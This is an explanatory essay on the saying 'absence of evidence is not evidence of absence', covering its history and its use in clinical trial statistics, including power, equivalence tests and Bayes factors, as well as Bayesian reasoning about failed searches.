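# "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence": the saying, its statistical defence and its limits

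## The saying, its origin and its possible meanings

Scientists, statisticians and politicians use the saying "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to warn against concluding that something does not exist, or that a treatment has no effect, merely because nobody has found evidence of it. Palaeontologists once made this mistake about the coelacanth, as the philosopher Matthew Brewer recounts in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* They knew the fish only from fossils, found none from after the Cretaceous period, and concluded that it had died out then. In 1938 fishermen caught a living coelacanth near the coast of South Africa.

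The advice is harder to apply than that case suggests, because "absence of evidence" can come about in different ways. Suppose a householder has no evidence of mice in her house. If she never looked, she has learned nothing. If she glanced round the kitchen at noon, she has learned barely more, since mice hide by day and she would probably have seen none even in an infested house. But if she left baited traps in every room for a month and found them all untouched, she has good reason to think the house is free of mice, because at least one trap would very likely have caught one if they had been there all month.

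These cases differ in their detection probability, which is the chance that a given search finds evidence of the thing if the thing is there. It is zero where nobody looks, low for the glance and high for the traps. The result alone does not reveal this probability, because a careless search and a thorough one can both find nothing. "Evidence of absence" is an observation that makes it less probable that the thing exists or that the effect is real. A month of untouched traps is clearly such an observation, but having no evidence because nobody searched is not.

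Two examples from the philosopher Douglas Walton, which Elliott Sober later took up, show how easily the difference slips out of sight. Someone sitting under a tin roof has no evidence that it is raining, and concludes that it is not. The same person has no evidence of a storm on Jupiter, and concludes that there is none. The conclusion about the rain is sensible and the one about Jupiter is silly, although the wording of the two arguments is the same. The philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, sets out Walton's diagnosis. Written in full, the argument about the rain has three lines:

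- I have no evidence that it is raining.
- If it were raining, I would have evidence that it is.
- Therefore it is not raining.

That is valid logic, and the middle line is true, because rain on a tin roof is loud. People rarely state the middle line. For Jupiter it would have to be "if there were a storm on Jupiter, I would have evidence of it", which is false for a person sitting at home. An astronomer with the right telescope pointed at the planet could assert it and draw the conclusion. So the premise is as much about the observer's means of finding out as about the storm. The observer doesn't have to be searching on purpose, since the person under the roof only needs to be awake. In practice the premise is seldom simply true or false, because a light drizzle might go unheard. A detection probability measures how likely the observer would be to notice the rain, which Walton's version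 treats as yes or no.

### From Hebron to the glaciers

People usually credit the saying to the astronomers Carl Sagan or Martin Rees, but it is older than both. William Wright, a clergyman, used a near version in *The Empire of the Hittites*, a paper he read to the Victoria Institute, a learned society in London. (Brewer dates it to 1887 and the society's printed volume is dated 1888, possibly because the talk was printed the year after it was given.) Wright was defending the story in Genesis in which Abraham buys a burial cave from Hittites at Hebron, in southern Palestine. Critics objected that ancient inscriptions contained few direct references to Hittites so far south. Wright answered that "the absence of evidence is not evidence". He argued that the Egyptian armies had followed the Syrian coast north before turning inland towards Megiddo and Kadesh, where they recorded the Hittites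 they found. They never went to Hebron, so they would not have recorded any Hittites there.

This is a claim about detection probability, and the reasoning is sound, because a record of military campaigns will miss a town that lay off the route. But it only removes an objection. The lack of Egyptian records about Hebron is no reason to believe that Hittites lived there, and Wright looked for support elsewhere, chiefly in the agreement between the Bible and the inscriptions on other points. He also reasoned in the opposite direction, arguing that a literate people who held off Egypt and Assyria for centuries could hardly have left no monuments. He therefore thought it reasonable to look for Hittite remains, and he identified the mysterious inscriptions at Hamah, in Syria, as Hittite.

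The modern wording appeared over the next few years. In an 1891 item in the *Live Stock Journal*, the writer lectures a Mr Fowler on "the distinction between absence of evidence and evidence of absence" (O'Toole, 2014). In a paper read in April 1895, the geologist W. J. Sollas complained about people who treat the one as the other (Goranson, 2014). Garson O'Toole and Stephen Goranson cited these examples in a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, headed *completing "absence of evidence..."*. Goranson had already traced the exact sentence to *The Glacialists' Magazine* of December 1895, where Thomas Sheppard quotes it as a remark by another geologist, Dugald Bell.

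Sheppard was writing about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Most geologists thought that glaciers had carried these stones, called erratics, but Henry Howorth had proposed in *Nature* in 1894 that Danish pirates had brought some of them over as anchors. If a great glacier had carried them, Howorth asked, where was its terminal moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its farthest advance? Sheppard replied that somebody had already identified a possible moraine. He then added, with Bell's remark, that even a missing moraine would not show that there had been no ice sheet. The saying was his second argument, and its strength depended on how reliably an ice sheet leaves a moraine that survives for geologists to find, which he would have had to argue separately.

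Bell did not treat the remark as a general rule. In 1897 he joined another dispute over the boulders, this time about how the ice had moved. One theory held that the sea had covered the land and floating ice had dropped the stones as it melted. Bell rejected this because the sea had left so little behind. If it had stood as high as the theory required, he wrote, it should have left "traces of itself in innumerable localities all over the country". He was sure that where one kind of trace was missing, others would turn up. He attributed the few reported traces to other causes.

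Brewer observes that Bell here broke the maxim that Sheppard credits to him. The two positions are reasonably consistent, though, if the maxim applies only where a search would probably have failed. Howorth relied on one kind of trace, whereas Bell relied on many kinds across a whole country. If each of twenty sites had only a one-in-five chance of preserving some mark of the sea, and the sites were independent of one another, the chance of finding no marks at any of them would be about 1 per cent. The sites may not have been independent, however, since a later glacier could have scraped them all clean at once. Bell saw this difficulty, and his case against the sea depends on his argument that the glacier explanation was untenable.

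### Rees, Project Cyclops and Sagan

The saying owes much of its later fame to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In the summer of 1971, Stanford University and NASA's Ames Research Center brought together a group of engineers and academics to design a system that could detect other civilisations by radio. Their report, *Project Cyclops* (Oliver and Billingham, 1971), puts the sentence at the head of its chapter on life in the universe and credits it to Martin Rees without giving a source. Rees, then at Cambridge and later Britain's Astronomer Royal, had lectured to the group on the scientific value of very large arrays of antennas, which may be how the line reached them. NASA issued the report in 1973, according to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018), and gave out 10,000 copies in the 25 years after the group first met, according to the SETI League's *Announcing the Reprint of the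 Cyclops Report*. The attribution to Rees spread with the report and was still current in *The New York Times* in March 2014, when Goranson wrote to the paper with the Victorian sources.

The sentence was an apt motto for the project because nobody had yet searched on anything like the scale that the group thought necessary, so the lack of signals was very weak evidence that nobody was sending them. The group proposed building about a thousand dishes, each 100 metres across, for 6 to 10 billion dollars in 1971 money. According to Fourmilab, the array was intended to detect deliberate beacons up to 1,000 light years away and stray transmissions, such as television, up to 100. It would have raised the detection probability enough for silence to begin to count as evidence against transmitters within its range. Oliver and Billingham did not plan for that outcome. They proposed to start with a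 small system and enlarge it until it succeeded or someone found a better technique, so their plan had no stage at which failure would lead anyone to doubt that there was something to find.

Carl Sagan, whom Oliver and Billingham cite in the same chapter, used the sentence in *The Dragons of Eden* in 1977. His better-known use of it is in a list of fallacies in his 1996 book *The Demon-Haunted World*, under "appeal to ignorance", which he defines as the idea that anything not yet "proved false must be true, and vice versa". In one of his two examples, somebody argues that there is no compelling evidence that UFOs are *not* visiting the Earth, so they exist and there is intelligent life elsewhere. In the other, somebody argues that there may be other worlds, but none is known to match the Earth's moral advancement, so humanity is still central to the universe. Sagan offers the saying as a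 reply to this "impatience with ambiguity".

So Sagan criticises both believers and disbelievers, and he starts with the believers. Taken literally, the saying fits only the disbelievers' argument, because the UFO enthusiast infers that something is present, not that it is absent. That may be why retellings tend to drop the UFOs. Stephens reports in his main text that Sagan used the motto against the argument that there is no evidence of intelligent life on other planets and hence no such life, though a footnote more fairly gives both directions. Sagan's point was that ignorance supports neither side, but without the UFOs he seems to be arguing for undiscovered aliens.

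Sagan, like Bell, was willing to argue from missing traces. Early in the same book, a driver asks about Atlantis, and Sagan answers that it has no oceanographic or geophysical support and that, as far as science can tell, it never existed. Evidence of a sunken continent would be hard to miss. Later he asks why mediums who claim to speak for the dead never pass on anything checkable, such as the location of Alexander the Great's tomb or the lost books of Sophocles. His unstated premise is the same as Walton's, that if the contact were real, some such information ought to have come through by now.

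### Evidence and proof

The saying is appealing partly because "evidence" can be taken to mean "proof". Proof settles a question, whereas evidence, as scientists and courts ordinarily use the word, only has to make one answer more probable than it was before. "Absence of proof is not proof of absence" is true. The householder with a month of untouched traps has not proved that there are no mice, since one wary mouse may have avoided them all. But it would be odd for her to say that she had learned nothing from the traps.

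Some of those who made the saying famous had proof in mind. Oliver and Billingham explain their epigraph a few lines below it, writing that there is as yet no hard evidence of intelligent life elsewhere, meaning "evidence amounting to proof". Rees uses the word in the same sense. Sagan likewise defines the fallacy in terms of what people have or have not "proved". Stephens accepts that the saying is correct on this reading, as a point about logical deduction. With the ordinary meaning of "evidence", the saying means that finding nothing never lowers the odds, which is a much bolder claim. Probability theory contradicts it whenever a search was more likely to turn something up if the thing was there than if it was not.

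The saying misleads when a speaker wins agreement with the modest reading and then relies on the bold one. The University of Queensland's *You look but do not find* reports that the physicist Marcelo Gleiser argued in 2019 that atheism is inconsistent with the scientific method, because atheists take an absence of evidence for God as evidence that there is no God. If Gleiser means only that the missing evidence does not prove that there is no God, many atheists can agree and remain atheists. To show that it should not even lower their confidence that God exists, he would need a further premise, that a God who existed would leave no more evidence than people now have. Some theologians hold this, but it is a substantive claim about God that does not follow from the saying. The same problem applies to Donald Rumsfeld's use of the saying about Iraqi weapons in 2002, when he was US Secretary of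 Defense.

On one remaining reading, the saying is true even with the ordinary meaning of "evidence". Stephens points out that "there is no evidence that the drug is harmful" differs from "there is evidence that the drug is harmless", and that if nobody has looked for side effects, the first statement gives no support to the second. A patient who hears only the first cannot tell whether a large trial found no evidence of harm or nobody looked for any. Medical writers had taken up the saying well before Stephens wrote. Hartung, Cottrell and Giffin used it as the title of an article in *Anesthesiology* in 1983, and Douglas Altman and Martin Bland gave the same title to a note on clinical trials in the *British Medical Journal* in 1995.

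## Why a non-significant trial does not show that a treatment has no effect

In a clinical trial, doctors look for a difference between treatments. They give one group of patients a new treatment and another group the old one, usually choosing at random who gets which, and count how many in each group recover. The counts rarely match exactly even if the treatments are equally good, because one group will happen to contain a few hardier patients. Suppose that in Trial A, an invented example, the old treatment cures 40 of 50 patients and the new one cures 42 of 50. The cure rates are 80 and 84 per cent, a difference of 4 percentage points that comes from two extra cures.

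Most researchers would start with the P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they saw if the treatments were equally good. By convention, a result is statistically significant if P is below 0.05. For Trial A the usual formula gives about 0.6, so the result is far from significant. But the calculation assumes that there is no difference, so a high P value means only that the data are compatible with that assumption. They may be just as compatible with others. An 8-point advantage for the new treatment fits Trial A about as well as no advantage, because the observed 4-point advantage is halfway between the two.

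Statistical power, or a trial's detection probability, is the chance that the trial gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. If the new treatment raised the cure rate from 80 to 85 per cent, a trial as small as Trial A would have only about a 10 per cent chance of a significant result. If it raised the rate to 95 per cent, the chance would be a little over 60 per cent. So Trial A had a fair chance of detecting a very large improvement but would probably have missed a modest one.

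The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Researchers usually calculate it at the 95 per cent level, using a method that captures the true value in 95 per cent of studies. For Trial A it runs from about −11 to +19 points, so the new treatment could be a good deal worse than the old one or a great deal better. A 95 per cent interval that includes zero corresponds to a P value above 0.05. The interval therefore shows whether the result was significant and also gives the range of compatible effects, which the words "not significant" leave out.

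### Altman and Bland's note

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling non-significant trials "negative". The word implies that the investigators have shown that there is no difference, when usually they have only failed to find evidence of one. Altman and Bland supported their objection with figures showing that most "negative" trials had limited ability to detect a difference.

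Freiman and colleagues surveyed 71 trials with P values above 0.1. Only 30 per cent were large enough to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting even a 50 per cent difference in effectiveness between the treatments. Few new treatments are that much better than the old ones, so most of the trials could easily have missed a realistic improvement. A similar sample of trials from 1988 was no better.

Altman and Bland's worst example is a trial comparing two emergency treatments for bleeding from swollen veins in the gullet. One was a drug called octreotide, and the other was sclerotherapy, in which a doctor injects the veins to seal them. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but enrolled 100. According to Altman and Bland, this gave the trial a 5 per cent chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the investigators thought worthwhile. Two identical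 treatments would also give a significant result about 5 per cent of the time, so the lack of significance gave almost no information about whether there was a difference of that size. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their own 95 per cent confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect can delay the use of a good treatment. Fibrinolytic drugs, such as streptokinase, dissolve blood clots. Of 24 trials that tested them in patients who had suffered a heart attack, only five gave a significant result, but when reviewers pooled the trials, they found a highly significant 22 per cent reduction in deaths. If the drugs had done nothing, only about one of the 24 trials should have reached significance by chance. Small trials of a useful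 drug, each with a 20 per cent chance of detecting the benefit, would be expected to produce about five significant results in 24. Altman and Bland say that the 19 non-significant trials led to a long delay before doctors appreciated the value of streptokinase.

At the end of the note, Altman and Bland accept that doctors should usually wait for positive evidence before adopting a new treatment. They are much less comfortable applying this rule to a possible public danger, because people remain exposed during the wait. They advise responding to a claim that there is "no evidence that A causes B" by first asking whether there are any data at all. If there are, they recommend looking for an estimate of the size of the association, with its confidence interval, because the P value alone may mislead.

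Null results can still be informative. Altman and Bland say that nobody can ever prove the absence of a relation, but they recommend looking for evidence against it, for example with case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. This advice assumes that a study can count against an effect. They object to treating a P value above 0.05, on its own, as showing that there is no effect.

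### A small trial and a large one

In a second invented trial, Trial B, the old treatment cures 1,600 of 2,000 patients and the new one cures 1,610 of 2,000.

| | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Cured by old treatment | 40 of 50 (80%) | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) |
| Cured by new treatment | 42 of 50 (84%) | 1,610 of 2,000 (80.5%) |
| Difference | 4 points | 0.5 points |
| P value | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 95% confidence interval | −11 to +19 points | −2 to +3 points |
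| Power to detect a rise from 80% to 85% | 10% | 99% |

The P values are almost the same, and a journal that printed only "not significant" would make the two trials look alike. But Trial B nearly rules out a 5-point difference in either direction, whereas Trial A is compatible with a difference three times that size. A hospital that would switch treatments for a 5-point gain could drop the idea after Trial B but would have learned little from Trial A.

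Equivalence testing makes this reasoning formal. The investigators choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, say 5 points either way. An ordinary test looks for evidence against the assumption that there is no difference, whereas an equivalence test looks for evidence against the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests separately whether the new treatment could be at least 5 points better and whether it could be at least 5 points worse. The investigators declare equivalence only if they can reject both. With the usual 5 per cent cut-off, this amounts to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points. Trial B's interval runs from −1.6 to +2.6 points, so it passes. Trial A's runs from about −9 to +17, so it fails. Trial A therefore shows neither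 that the treatments differ nor that any difference is too small to matter.

The conclusion then depends on the margin. If the patients who are not cured die, a 2-point difference means 20 lives in every 1,000 patients, and Trial B cannot rule out a difference of that size. This is why Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, want researchers who know the subject to set the margin before they collect data. Someone who chooses it afterwards can nearly always find one wide enough to support a claim of no meaningful difference.

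High power does not fully replace the confidence interval. Imagine a trial with 80 per cent power to detect a 5-point difference, which finds a difference of 3.4 points with a P value of 0.06. Although the trial was fairly large and the result non-significant, it should not count against the treatment, because the observed difference favours the treatment and is closer to 5 points than to zero. Power describes how likely a trial was, before it began, to detect a given difference. Once the results are in, the size of the observed difference matters as well as whether it is significant.

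A Bayes factor measures the evidence more directly. In the form that Pawel and colleagues use, it is a kind of likelihood ratio, the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one. A value well above 1 is evidence of absence, a value well below 1 is evidence that the effect exists, and a value near 1 means that the data barely favour either. By convention, 3 counts as "substantial" evidence and 10 as "strong". Because "there is an effect" covers effects of every size, the analyst has to specify in advance which sizes are plausible. If real differences between treatments of this sort follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the Bayes factor is about 1.5 for Trial A and 7 for Trial B. With a standard deviation of 5 points, Trial B's falls to about 4, because the curve then assumes smaller effects, which are harder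 to distinguish from none.

This kind of Bayes factor assesses whether an effect is exactly zero, while an equivalence test assesses whether it is close enough to zero to be negligible, so the two can disagree when a study is very large. In one cancer paper and its replication, Pawel and colleagues found three effects where the data were incompatible with an effect of zero but compatible with a negligible one. For a doctor deciding what to prescribe, usually all that matters is whether the effect is negligible. Some statisticians think this is also the only sensible question, because two different treatments will hardly ever have exactly the same effect. John Tukey wrote that the effects of A and B "are always different—for some decimal place".

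These methods sometimes show that a non-significant trial is good evidence of no effect. Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, calculated Bayes factors for 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average, they found strong evidence that the treatment had no effect. The strength of that evidence varied a good deal between results, and the P value did not reliably predict it. Sample size was a better predictor, but still an imperfect one. The *New England Journal* publishes larger trials than most journals do, so null results elsewhere probably provide weaker evidence of no effect.

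### Mad cows and cot mattresses

One of the hazards that Altman and Bland mentioned in August 1995 was the possibility that people could catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") from cattle. Vets had identified BSE in British herds in 1986, and for years afterwards ministers assured the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the British government announced that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in unusually young patients. Exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. Laboratory work soon strengthened the link by showing that the infectious agent in the patients behaved like the one in cattle. The new form has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

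The earlier lack of human cases was weak evidence of safety because the disease takes years to produce symptoms. Someone who ate infected beef in the mid-1980s would probably still have seemed healthy in 1990, so doctors could have watched every hospital in the country and found no cases.

The other hazard was antimony in cot mattresses. Manufacturers used an antimony compound as a fire retardant, and British television had recently aired a theory that a fungus growing in the mattress turned the compound into a poisonous gas that killed sleeping babies. An expert group under Lady Limerick investigated and reported in 1998 that the fungus was rare on cot mattresses and no more common on those of babies who had died. Tests under conditions like those in a real cot did not produce the gas. Babies who had died unexpectedly had no more antimony in their tissues than babies who had died of known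 causes. The group concluded that there was no evidence that such compounds caused cot deaths.

That conclusion contains the same words, "no evidence", that people had used about the mattresses in 1995, but it was far more informative, because at least one of these investigations should have found some sign of harm if the gas had been killing babies in any number. In 1995 an official could truthfully have said that there was no clear evidence of harm from either hazard, and nobody could have told from that statement which one was real.

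### How common the error still is

Phil Alderson reused the note's title for a 2004 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, in which he asked researchers to report uncertain results clearly. One of his examples was a trial of two programmes to prevent HIV infection. In one group the rate of new infections was 0.94 times the rate in the comparison group, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.45. In the other the ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.58. Even with a ratio of 1.00, the second programme could have prevented more than a third of infections or increased them by more than half. Altman and Bland replied that year in a letter headed *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*.

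Researchers began to report confidence intervals, but many still ignored them. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, examined 50 trials with non-significant main results, published in four leading medical journals between 2017 and 2020. All but two gave a confidence interval in the abstract. Researchers still concluded in 28 of the abstracts that there was no difference between the treatments, and in another 19 they focused on the lack of significance. They plainly described the result as uncertain in only one. Only four of the 50 trial reports included a proper justification for the conclusion.

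ORBITA, one of the trials that Hemming and colleagues discuss, compared a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries with a placebo procedure in 230 patients with angina. Patients who had the real procedure could exercise for 16.6 seconds longer (confidence interval −8.9 to +42.0 seconds). The investigators had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which is well inside that interval. They wrote in their abstract that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo.

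Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect can also make studies that agree seem to conflict. Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019), in *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, describe two studies of whether certain anti-inflammatory drugs raise the risk of an irregular heartbeat. Both found a 20 per cent increase. The earlier study had an interval from 9 to 33 per cent and was significant. The later one was less precise and non-significant, with an interval from a 3 per cent decrease to a 48 per cent increase. Its investigators reported "no association" and said their findings contradicted the earlier ones. Amrhein and colleagues, with more than 800 signatories, called for researchers to stop sorting results into significant and non-significant. They cited surveys of 791 articles in five journals, which found that about half the articles wrongly took non-significance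 to mean no effect.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated well-known laboratory experiments to check their reliability, made a version of this mistake. When the original result was non-significant, the project counted the repeat as a success if it was non-significant too, and 11 of 15 repeats passed. Pawel and colleagues point out that a repeat can pass this way just by being so small that it could hardly find anything. They reanalysed all 15 pairs using equivalence tests and Bayes factors. Even with a generous equivalence margin of 0.74 standard deviations, close to what social and medical scientists conventionally call a large effect, only four pairs passed the equivalence test in both the original and the repeat. Only one pair had a Bayes factor above 3 in both, and it narrowly failed the equivalence test, so no pair passed both methods. Most of the rest are inconclusive,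 because the effects may well be absent but the experiments were too small to show it. To get 11 successes with the equivalence test, Pawel and colleagues would have had to treat differences of more than two standard deviations as negligible.

The highest estimate comes from psychology. For *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals that mentioned a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76 to 85 per cent of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4 to 8 per cent openly considered that the effect might exist and the study had missed it. Earlier surveys had put the error at 38, 63 and 72 per cent. The new estimate is higher partly because Murphy and colleagues counted softer wording, such as "the groups were similar", which two of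 the earlier surveys had not counted as an error. When an article contained both a correct statement and a mistaken one, they also usually chose the mistaken one because they considered it more revealing. Their estimate that 54 to 62 per cent of articles explicitly claimed no effect in the wider population is closer to the figures from medicine. They found no significant change between 2009 and 2021, but this does not show that the rate stayed the same.

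Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, still describe the error as one of the most widespread in the scientific literature, and they recommend equivalence testing to avoid it. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026), they estimate that it occurs in about half of research papers and conference presentations. A reader of that article called this puritanical, arguing that trained scientists can look at the numbers for themselves and that policing the wording only produces stock phrases. The objection has some merit, since "we found no difference" can be an innocent description of the data. Tomek answered that many people read quickly and have little feel for statistical power. In Tomek's view, the greater harm comes when other papers cite the claim. "We did not detect a significant difference"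 becomes "there was no difference", and anyone who wants to know how hard the original researchers looked has to find their paper.

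## When a failed search counts as evidence against something

A trial with low power is a search that would probably miss a real effect. Probability theory has a rule for how much any failed search, in medicine or elsewhere, should change someone's mind.

Suppose the householder who worries about mice thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she has them. She sets one trap, which would have a 50 per cent chance of catching a mouse overnight if there were any. She therefore has a 25 per cent chance of finding a mouse in the morning, which would make her certain. An empty trap should lower her estimate to 33 per cent, because only then does the average of her two possible estimates tomorrow, weighted by their chances, equal the 50 per cent she holds tonight. If an empty trap left her at 50 per cent, that average would be 62.5 per cent (a quarter of 100 plus three quarters of 50), and she ought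 to raise her estimate tonight, before looking.

The same holds for any hypothesis H, such as "there are mice", and any evidence E that a search might find:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)

The probability of a hypothesis H before a search (the prior) is a weighted average of its two possible probabilities afterwards (the posteriors), so it must lie between them. If finding evidence E would raise the probability of H, failing to find E must lower it, as long as neither outcome was certain beforehand. In *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens suggests calling this the "risk principle", because an experiment that could support a hypothesis must also be able to count against it.

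The size of the change depends on two numbers. One is the detection probability, d. The other is the false alarm probability, f, which is the chance that the search seems to find the thing when it is not there. It is easiest to work in odds, the probability that the thing is there divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after a failed search = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding nothing if the thing is there divided by the chance of finding nothing if it is not. The table starts from a 50 per cent probability that the thing is there and assumes no false alarms.

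| Search that finds nothing | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One search, d = 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| One search, d = 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| One search, d = 0.05 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Sixty independent searches, d = 0.05 each | 0.046 | 4% |
| Sixty searches with the same blind spot, d = 0.05 each | 0.95 | 49% |

Sixty weak searches can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. In the last row, whatever escaped the first search would escape all the others. Real searches usually fall between the last two rows. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that any mice in the house never touch cheese, and that otherwise each cheese trap has a 10 per cent chance of a catch. The first trap still has a detection probability of 5 per cent. But sixty empty traps bring the probability of mice down only to 33 per cent, and six thousand would do no better, so she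 would learn more from one trap baited with peanut butter than from more cheese traps.

How likely something is after a failed search also depends on how likely it was before. Stephens points out that a failed search can lower the probability of something and still leave it likely. Someone who was 90 per cent sure there were mice should still be 82 per cent sure after a failed search with d = 0.5.

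A find and a failure can also differ greatly in strength as evidence. If d is 0.05 and f is 0.001, a find multiplies the odds by 50 and a failure multiplies them by 0.95. Starting from 50 per cent, the searcher has about a 2.5 per cent chance of ending at 98 per cent and a 97.5 per cent chance of ending at just under 49 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two results still average 50 per cent. In many scientific searches, a success would be major news but a failure barely changes the odds, which is probably part of the saying's appeal.

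### When the saying is exactly true

A failed search is not evidence either way when d equals f, because finding nothing is then equally likely whether or not the thing is there. The simplest case is when nobody searched, so both numbers are zero. Stephens gives a less obvious one, in which a friend staying at a cabin covers up any bear tracks that appear in the snow around it. A lack of tracks would normally be evidence that no bear had visited, but here the snow will be smooth whether or not one did.

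If f is larger than d, finding nothing makes the thing more probable. This happens whenever the thing suppresses its own traces. Stephens recalls the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog does not bark at an intruder. The silence is evidence against a stranger, who would probably have made the dog bark, and evidence for an intruder the dog knew, since it would be expected to stay quiet for someone familiar.

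### Is the saying false, nearly true or about something else?

In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on Read the Sequences, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that in probability theory absence of evidence is "always" evidence of absence, though it may be very weak. This holds because he limits the claim to cases where seeing the evidence would have raised the probability of the hypothesis, which excludes the example of the friend in the cabin.

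His example of weak evidence is gaps in the fossil record, because fossils form so rarely. He thinks it futile to dwell on the gaps when there are many strong finds on the other side. If there are no finds at all, he writes, "it is time to worry", and he mentions the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations. Without any finds, nothing outweighs the failed searches, but each one is as weak as evidence as it was before, so how much to worry still depends on how good the searches were.

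Elliott Sober accepts the same mathematics but is more sympathetic to the saying. According to Brewer, he regards it as strictly false but close to true in the many cases where a search would probably have failed even if the thing were there. When something makes a small difference, Sober writes, it "often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference". That is usually so for a single search, but the errors add up over many. Someone who ignores each of sixty independent failed searches will still put the probability at 50 per cent when it should have fallen to 4.

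Strevens objects that Sober's reading makes people who use the saying look disingenuous, because they say "not evidence" when they mean "a little evidence". He also worries about giving creationists a rhetorical victory over gaps in the fossil record. He instead takes the saying to mean that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence, where evidence is objective to the extent that investigators can agree on the likelihood ratio.

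Suppose an expedition digs for a fossil of a creature intermediate between two living species. If the creature never existed, the expedition will certainly not find one. If it did exist, the chance d of finding a fossil depends on where the creature lived, how it died, what ate it and whether anyone dug in the right place. One palaeontologist might put d at 0.01 and another at 0.9. After a failed dig, the first should multiply the odds that the creature existed by 0.99 and the second by 0.1. Both lower the odds, but Strevens thinks this agreement is worthless without some agreement on the size of the change, because they still cannot tell whether the creature probably never existed or whether they need to dig more.

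The disputed number, d, also enters the calculation when the expedition succeeds. Strevens replies to this objection that d does no harm in that case, because a fossil of the creature proves that it existed, whether d was 0.01 or 0.9. The reply also works when the question is whether the two species share an ancestor, although a find is then not conclusive. Suppose the intermediate creature must have existed if they do, and had a 10 per cent chance of existing if they do not. A find then multiplies the odds on a shared ancestor by 10, because d appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels out. After a failed dig it does not cancel. The odds hardly change if the creature, supposing it existed, had a 1 per cent chance of leaving a fossil that the expedition would find, but they fall by a factor of about nine if that chance was 90 per cent.

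This is the best explanation of why careful scientists treat successful and failed searches so differently. But it implies that no amount of failed searching is scientific evidence against something's existence, unless the search covers every possible place. Strevens calls this implication "rather extreme" and says he is interpreting the saying, not defending it.

The conclusion follows only if investigators can't narrow their disagreement about d, and often they can. The householder, for example, could estimate d by releasing ten marked mice and counting how many her traps catch. The investigators also don't need to agree on an exact figure. If they all accept that d was at least 0.5, and there are no false alarms, they must all accept that the failure cut the odds by at least half. Strevens's argument applies best to the deep past, where nobody can run a trial like the one with marked mice.

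Brewer's view also concerns the deep past. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when the Earth's crust began to move in plates. Some rocks, including a bluish one called blueschist, seem to form only when plates collide or slide under one another. Apart from a few disputed examples of one other kind, all the known examples of these rocks are about a billion years old or younger. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the present episode of plate movement began then. Others reply that older examples have not survived.

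Brewer argues that geologists should treat the missing rocks as evidence of absence, even if evidence that old was never likely to survive, because doing so gives them things to investigate. Stern has to defend the claim that the rocks would have lasted. One of his arguments is that the frequencies of the different kinds of rock rise and fall together, which they should not do if erosion had wiped out the early record, because erosion affects each kind differently. His opponents have to explain the gap. Perhaps a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster and destroyed the blueschist, or perhaps early plate movement did not make any.

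This is sensible advice about research. Some geologists have quoted the saying while suggesting that the early Earth may be too remote to picture, and that attitude discourages work. But Brewer has given a reason to investigate, which is different from a reason to believe. A geologist who thinks the missing rocks are weak evidence can study how blueschist survives without first accepting Stern's date, and she has good reason to, because the strength of the evidence depends on the answer. Brewer also says that scientists should act as if the hypothesis were true while they test it. That does little harm when the question is the age of plate tectonics, but it would be poor advice for a drug regulator who had seen one small trial with no side effects.

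### Earl Warren and the missing sabotage

On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional committee in San Francisco that Japanese Americans on the coast were a danger. Neither the FBI nor the military had found any evidence of spying or sabotage, according to the Los Angeles Times (2021). Warren called the quiet "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and said he believed that disaster had been timed for a different date. Yudkowsky quotes an account by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that calls Warren the governor, but the official record, *National Defense Migration*, shows that he was attorney general.

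Yudkowsky uses the case to show that a lack of sabotage cannot be evidence of a plot. Secret saboteurs might well wait, so the lack of sabotage is only weak evidence that there are none. But a population with no saboteurs is even more likely to commit no sabotage. The possibility of a delayed attack can at most bring d down towards zero, which makes the lack of sabotage uninformative.

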